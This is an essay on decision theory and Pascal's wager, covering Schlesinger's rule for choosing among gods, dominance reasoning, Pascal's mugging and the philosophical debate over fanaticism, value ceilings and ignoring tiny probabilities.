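Neither religion dominates the other, so someone who accepts only dominance may choose either. Schlesinger's rule favours the demanding one, as does expected utility calculated with surreal numbers, since 0.10ω + 4.5 is greater than 0.05ω + 9.5.

This also limits dominance as a reply to the mixed-strategies objection. Tarsney presents it as a simple reply, and it is one when believing makes earthly life no worse. But suppose a person has a 0.1 credence in God, and that life without heaven is worth 9 to a believer and 10 to an unbeliever. Wagering outright gives a 0.1 chance of a value of at least 10. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager gives a 0.55 chance, because the person remains an unbeliever half the time and might reach heaven otherwise. The outright wager therefore no longer dominates the coin toss, so the effect of belief on earthly life still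 matters under dominance.

Tarsney can recover part of the result. People are usually uncertain how well things will go, for reasons unrelated to the choice they face. If that background uncertainty is wide enough, it can make one option dominate another when neither would otherwise. In one of his examples, the background follows a peaked curve with long tails and a scale of 1,000 units. A bet with a 0.01 chance of an infinite prize, and nothing otherwise, then dominates any sure gain up to slightly more than 10 units. A few extra units rarely determine whether the total reaches a given level, so even a small chance of heaven can outweigh them.

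With the same background uncertainty, the demanding religion in the table dominates the easier one. But the scale of that uncertainty must be at least about 92 units to justify giving up 5 units, and a sacrifice ten times as large would need ten times the uncertainty. So dominance can support making a modest sacrifice for a better chance of heaven, whereas Schlesinger's rule would have a person make any finite sacrifice.

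A gamble can have infinite expected value without offering an infinite prize. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Adding one unit to every prize makes the game better, and the new version dominates the original. Schlesinger's rule can't rank the new version higher, because the odds are the same in both and there is no single prize to try to win.

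### The most probable god and the best chance of the prize

Schlesinger's two wordings, to bet on the most probable outcome and to raise one's chance of the prize, led to different answers about the predestinarian god. The answers can also differ when every god saves all of his own followers, for example, if god A saves only his own, while gods B and C each save both B's followers and C's.

| Follow | Credence in that god | Chance of the prize |
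|---|---|---|
| God A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| God B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| God C | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A is the most probable god, but a follower of B has a better chance of salvation. The theories that support Schlesinger's rule all support the second wording, which favors B. Following B is worth about 0.6ω in surreal numbers and scores 0.6 on Bartha's measure, and if the two religions are equally burdensome, following B dominates following A. Bartha advises choosing the most probable god, but in his example each god rewards only his own followers, so the most probable god also offers the best chance of salvation.

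This makes Schlesinger's task harder, because showing that a perfect God is more probable than each of his rivals isn't enough if some rivals accept one another's followers. If the perfect God saves all of his own followers, a credence above one half in him would be enough, since all the other gods together would then be less probable, but Schlesinger did not intend the appeal to simplicity to establish a probability that high.

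### Better heavens and worse hells

Both wordings also assume that the gods offer equally good prizes. Jackson and Rogers imagine one heaven that repeats a mildly happy moment forever, worth 1 unit a day, and another that repeats a moment of great joy, worth 100 units a day. Suppose following one god gives a person a 0.1 chance of the mild heaven, and following another gives a 0.01 chance of the joyful one. Schlesinger's rule, read literally, favours the likelier god. Jackson and Rogers would compare the bets over longer and longer finite periods. After n days the first bet is worth 0.1n and the second n, so the second is ten times as good for any n. They therefore treat it as ten times as good over eternity.

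Their method assumes that a finite being can enjoy only a finite amount of happiness at any moment. Without that limit, a religion could win every comparison by promising enough. Bartha considers such a promise, in which a god called Argle offers endless finite happiness and another called Bargle offers infinite happiness at every moment. He proposes that the two prizes should count as equal from an earthly standpoint, just as two very distant stars keep the same relative position as the Earth moves, even if one is much further away. The choice between the gods then depends only on their probabilities. If a person instead counts Bargle's heaven as infinitely better than Argle's, Bargle is the better bet however improbable he is.

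Bartha doesn't think rationality requires his proposal, which would awkwardly favour a 0.1 chance of the mild heaven over a 0.0999 chance of one a hundred times as pleasant. Jackson and Rogers's ratios avoid both extremes, at least for heavens whose happiness one can measure by the day. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) offers a more general technique that assigns infinite values to sums that grow without limit. These values come from the hyperreal numbers, another system with many sizes of infinity. The technique allows comparisons between endless streams of happiness, and between options with infinite expected values. These methods take into account how good a heaven is, which Schlesinger's rule leaves out, so a person who uses them no longer chooses by probability alone.

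The rule can still work when the gods punish as well as reward. In Saka's example, Yahweh and Allah damn each other's worshippers. If a person gives one of them a credence of 0.3 and the other 0.2, following the likelier god gives a 0.3 chance of heaven and a 0.2 chance of hell, and following the other reverses these chances. If the earthly burdens are the same, following the likelier god is better by stochastic dominance, even though both expected utilities are undefined.

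In other cases Schlesinger's rule leaves a tie that the threat of hell can break. Jackson and Rogers imagine a man called Peter, who gives a credence of 0.2 to universalism, 0.03 each to Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam, and 0.01 to Christianity, with the rest going to views that have no endless afterlife. Universalism is the most probable view with an eternal reward, but if it is true, Peter is rewarded whatever he does. Following any one of Mormonism, Hinduism or Islam gives him a 0.23 chance of endless happiness, so the rule leaves them tied. In the example, Islam threatens unbelievers with twice as much pain as either of the other two, which makes it the best bet by a ratio of 5 to 4.

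The rule is least helpful when the bet with the best chance of heaven also has the greater chance of hell. Suppose we give a credence of 0.05 to god A, who saves his followers and damns everyone else, and a credence of 0.5 to god B, who saves his followers and leaves everyone else alone.

| | Heaven | Neither | Hell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Follow B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

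Schlesinger's rule favours B, because it depends only on the chance of the prize. Dominance favours neither. Bartha's proposal, with hell as the base, counts heaven and ordinary life as equally good, so one should follow A to be sure of escaping hell. With surreal numbers, the answer depends on how bad hell is. If heaven is worth ω and hell is worth −ω, following B is worth about 0.45ω and following A only 0.05ω. But if hell is more than nine times as bad as heaven is good, following A is better, even though A is only a tenth as probable as B.

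## Pascal's mugging and the cost of ranking by probability (2007 to the present)

Schlesinger's rule applies only to infinite rewards, but a large enough finite reward can also make a strange bet look rational. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if a person gives it any nonzero probability that could be written out in decimals, multiplying by 3^^^^3 still leaves a vast number of expected deaths.

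Yudkowsky was worried about an artificial intelligence that gave higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The number 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, so adding it to a threat can multiply the stakes enormously while hardly lowering the probability. Yudkowsky doesn't mention Schlesinger, but Schlesinger also measured simplicity by the length of a complete statement, and anyone who sets probabilities by that measure has the same problem.

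Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over a wallet containing 10 livres. He promises to bring back ten times the money, then 2,000 times. Pascal gives him perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning 100 livres, but far less of returning 20,000, since he doubts the man has that much. The mugger then claims magical powers to provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the man has these powers and will keep whatever promise he makes. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return.

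E(pay) = 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

E(keep the wallet) = 0

Pascal hands over his wallet because paying has an expected utility of 99 and refusing has an expected utility of 0. Schlesinger's tie-breaking principle doesn't apply, since the two options are not tied. Pascal could keep his wallet by choosing the more probable gain even when expected utilities differ, but someone who always chose that way would prefer a certain penny to a 99 per cent chance of a fortune.

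Pascal may have been wrong to assign the same probability to every promise. Jackson and Rogers suggest that credence should fall in proportion to the size of the promise, and that a mugger who asks for Pascal's probability before making his offer has given a reason to distrust him. If Pascal's credence in the final offer were 10⁻²⁰, his expected gain from paying would be only a hundredth of a day, which is worth less than the wallet. This reply works if credence falls fast enough for every possible promise, which is hard to guarantee.

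### A mugger who offers infinite bliss

Suppose the mugger instead promises endless happiness, and Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver it is 10⁻¹⁵. Pascal already has some chance of heaven, so paying and refusing both have infinite expected utility. Schlesinger's rule therefore applies, and Pascal has to compare how each use of the money would change his chance of an infinite reward. The figures might look like this.

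| Use of the 10 livres | Addition to the chance of an infinite reward |
|---|---|
| Pay the mugger | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Pay a rival mugger who seems twice as credible | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Give to the poor, which might please God | 10⁻⁹ |
| Buy dinner | 0 |

Pascal should refuse both muggers if he would otherwise give the money to the poor, but pay the more credible one if he would otherwise buy dinner. The rule therefore ranks muggers without ruling them out, and it sets no limit on how much a mugger can demand. Pascal would have to hand over even his house unless keeping it, or using it in some other way, gave him a better chance of bliss.

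Jackson and Rogers make a similar point about the poor. Most religions care how people spend their money, so other infinite considerations could outweigh the mugger's offer. They also doubt that accepting such offers is always irrational, since a dying patient may sensibly try a risky new treatment. But patients usually have far better odds than one in a quadrillion. The appeal to charity also doesn't help someone who would otherwise have spent the money on dinner.

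Schlesinger's rule does block one kind of mugging. Jackson and Rogers worry about a "super-worldview", a religion that promises more pleasure than any other and so has the highest expected value even when hardly anyone believes it. Suppose an ordinary religion has a credence of 0.1 and promises 10 units of happiness a day for ever, while its rival has a credence of 10⁻⁹ and promises 10¹² units a day. By Jackson and Rogers's method, the ordinary religion is worth 1 expected unit a day and the rival 1,000. Schlesinger's rule ranks the two by probability alone, so it favours the ordinary religion.

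Jackson and Rogers's assumption that happiness at any one moment is finite doesn't block the super-worldview, because the rival in the example offers only a finite amount each day and could offer ten times more tomorrow. They need to assume a fixed maximum. If no human being can enjoy more than 100 units a day, the rival's expected value is at most 10⁻⁷ units a day, and it loses easily.

### When every choice is a tie

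The problem extends beyond Pascal's mugging to ordinary choices. If Duff and Hájek are right that almost anything a person does leaves some chance of ending up in heaven, then almost every choice is between options with infinite expected value, and Schlesinger's tie-breaker decides all of these choices.

Schlesinger's rule defeats Bostrom's original mugger. A quadrillion happy days can't outweigh even the slightest reduction in the chance of eternal happiness, and Jackson and Rogers use this as a reply to finite muggings. Unfortunately, the rule also overrides ordinary goods. Suppose a patient can have an operation with or without an anaesthetic, and thinks the pain would make her later conversion more likely by one in a trillion. Under the rule, she should refuse the anaesthetic. Jackson and Rogers accept the general principle, writing that "the finite will only come in to break ties among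 infinite options".

Yudkowsky had thought the original wager easy to dismiss, because one can argue that with so many possible gods the infinite expectations cancel out. Schlesinger's rule blocks this reply by breaking the ties. Tiny differences in probability then matter as much in the infinite case as Yudkowsky feared they would in the finite one.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) describes what philosophers call fanaticism as the view that one should accept any finite loss for a tiny chance of a gain, provided the gain is large enough.

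The link between Schlesinger and fanaticism is Bostrom's own. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, was looking for a way to choose between acts when the universe may contain infinite value whatever anyone does. He took up a version of the tie-breaking rule from Schlesinger's 1988 book *New Perspectives on Old-Time Religion*, that "one is to choose that which is most probable to secure the reward". This already concerns the chance of getting the reward, as the better of the two 1994 wordings does. Bostrom's Extended Decision Rule adds infinite losses and a role for finite values:

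1. Choose the act with the greatest value of P(infinite good) − P(infinite bad), where each probability is conditional on the act. "Infinite good" means that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad, and "infinite bad" means the reverse.
2. If several acts tie, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world contains only finite value.

Bostrom wrote the rule for the value of whole worlds, but it can be adapted to a single person by replacing infinite good and bad with heaven and hell. Suppose one religion gives a 0.3 chance of heaven and a 0.2 chance of hell, and another gives a 0.2 chance of heaven and no chance of hell. Schlesinger's rule selects the first because it gives the higher chance of heaven. Bostrom's selects the second because its chance of heaven exceeds its chance of hell by 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the first. The second religion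 is safer and seems the more sensible choice.

His rule is still fanatical, as he points out. If an act raised the probability of infinite good by less than a trillionth of one per cent, the rule would require the act even if it also wiped out a million human species. Finite values count only when the infinite considerations balance exactly, and Bostrom doubts that they ever would. A person's credences depend on analogies, hunches and the word of various authorities, and it would be "almost miraculous" if all of these cancelled out to the last decimal place. If they didn't, a hunch could decide whether the rule requires sacrificing a planet.

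A believer in Schlesinger's perfect God can reply that such a God would presumably care about ordinary morality. Bostrom considers a god who rewards humanity with heaven if it behaves well enough by ordinary moral standards. Feeding the hungry would then improve the chance of infinite good and massacring people would lower it, so the rule would mostly agree with ordinary morality. But on this reply, cruelty is wrong because it lowers the odds of heaven, which Bostrom finds too weak a basis for condemning genocide. The reply also gives no weight to goods to which God is indifferent.

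### Putting a ceiling on value

One way to refuse the muggers is to deny that value can grow without limit. Suppose nothing could be worth more to a person than a million happy days. A mugger's offer of infinite bliss, if it has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, is then worth at most 10⁻¹⁵ × 10⁶ happy days, or a billionth of a happy day.

Heaven also becomes worth a million days at most. Expected utility then ranks gods A, B and C as it did when the prize was finite, so there is no tie for Schlesinger's rule to break. But a wager on C is worth only 1,000 days, so a devout life that requires giving up 2,000 is no longer worth living for C's sake. Someone who gives a perfect God one chance in a million would expect to gain only one day by wagering on him. Schlesinger would have to show that a perfect God is fairly probable, whereas he had only tried to show that such a God is more probable than his rivals.

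A ceiling also makes people oddly cautious. A person with a guaranteed 999,500 days would turn down a 99.9 per cent chance of any reward, however large, since that chance could be worth no more than 999,000. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this feature timid, and prove that avoiding timidity also has serious drawbacks. Their argument starts with a sure good and repeatedly cuts the chance of winning by one per cent, while making the prize as much bigger as one likes. Each change looks like an improvement, but after 3,437 of them the chance is below 10⁻¹⁵, about as bad as the mugger's offer. Theories that accept such gambles are what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. To refuse the final gamble, one must either reject one of the small changes however large the new prize, which is timid, or deny that a series of improvements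 always adds up to an improvement.

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Toby Ord objects that a ceiling on value changes people's values even where nothing infinite is at stake. One could no longer hold that an extra happy life adds the same value however many others there are. An *introduction to expected value fanaticism* on Utilitarianism.net adds that events on distant planets or thousands of years ago could affect what people ought to do now. If lives elsewhere have already brought the world's value close to its ceiling, more good here counts for less. This seems a serious objection to a ceiling on the value of the whole world, but it is weaker against Pascal's bettor, who is thinking about his own happiness and can reasonably ignore distant or ancient lives.

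### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another option is to keep infinite value but ignore any outcome below some probability, say one in a trillion. This excludes the muggers' claims but keeps gods A, B and C, which Schlesinger's rule can still rank. The approach looks ideal for him. It gives up Pascal's claim that any positive credence is enough, but Schlesinger's argument depends much less on that claim than Pascal's did.

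However, the threshold doesn't stop the tie-breaker from determining everything. The patient who refuses an anaesthetic is comparing, perhaps, a 0.1 chance of heaven with a chance of 0.100000000001. Neither is tiny, so a rule against tiny probabilities doesn't affect the comparison. She would have to ignore tiny differences as well, and these add up. Someone who ignored any change smaller than one in a million would sell 0.0000009 of her chance of heaven for a penny. After 100,000 such sales she would have $1,000, and her chance of heaven would have fallen by 0.09.

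*Infinite Ethics* also raises the problem of where to put the threshold. A high threshold would lead people to ignore serious risks such as nuclear accidents, but one low enough to include a meltdown at a particular reactor would also include the possibility that the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks more likely. He considers ignoring infinite values altogether, however probable they are, but that can distort ordinary decisions. A research council that ignored infinite worlds might reject the better of two physics proposals only because the theory behind it implied an infinite universe. This remedy would also defeat Schlesinger's argument, because it removes heaven from the calculation.

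### Accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers now think fanaticism is true. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, compares saving one life for certain with funding speculative research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many future lives. Expected value favours the research, and Wilkinson defends that verdict. His version of fanaticism holds that for any modest good and any positive probability, there is a finite prize large enough that a gamble offering it at that probability is better than getting the modest good for certain.

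If Wilkinson is right, fanaticism is no longer an objection to Schlesinger's rule. But Wilkinson's principle compares a gamble with a modest certainty, so it doesn't settle which of two infinite gambles to take. Schlesinger would still need his rule for that, and he would have to apply it to every god with a positive credence, including those that sensible people find ridiculous. An invented god could determine the choice whenever the serious ones were evenly balanced. He would also have to pay the mugger whenever he had no better use for the money.

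The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that even people who reject fanaticism should act much as fanatics do. Unless they are certain that fanaticism is false, its infinite stakes will outweigh the finite stakes of other theories. The argument seems circular, because weighing theories by probability times stakes is already a fanatical way to choose between them. Someone who thinks value has a ceiling can also apply that ceiling when choosing between theories.

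Ord admits in *Evaluating the Infinite* that his own hyperreal values are fanatical. His best guess at a solution is that morality can demand only so much, so a fanatical choice might be better without being required. Applied to the wager, this would let an unbeliever grant that wagering is the better bet and still decline it. Bostrom had already noticed that such limits restrict how much a person must sacrifice but not what the sacrifice should go toward, which fanaticism also affects. A person who gives only a little would still do best to give it to the mugger.

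Tarsney's stochastic-dominance test is more moderate. With the kind of background uncertainty in his 2019 example, it would require a person to give up a happy day for a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of bliss only if the scale of that uncertainty were about a quadrillion happy days, and few people are that unsure how their lives will go.
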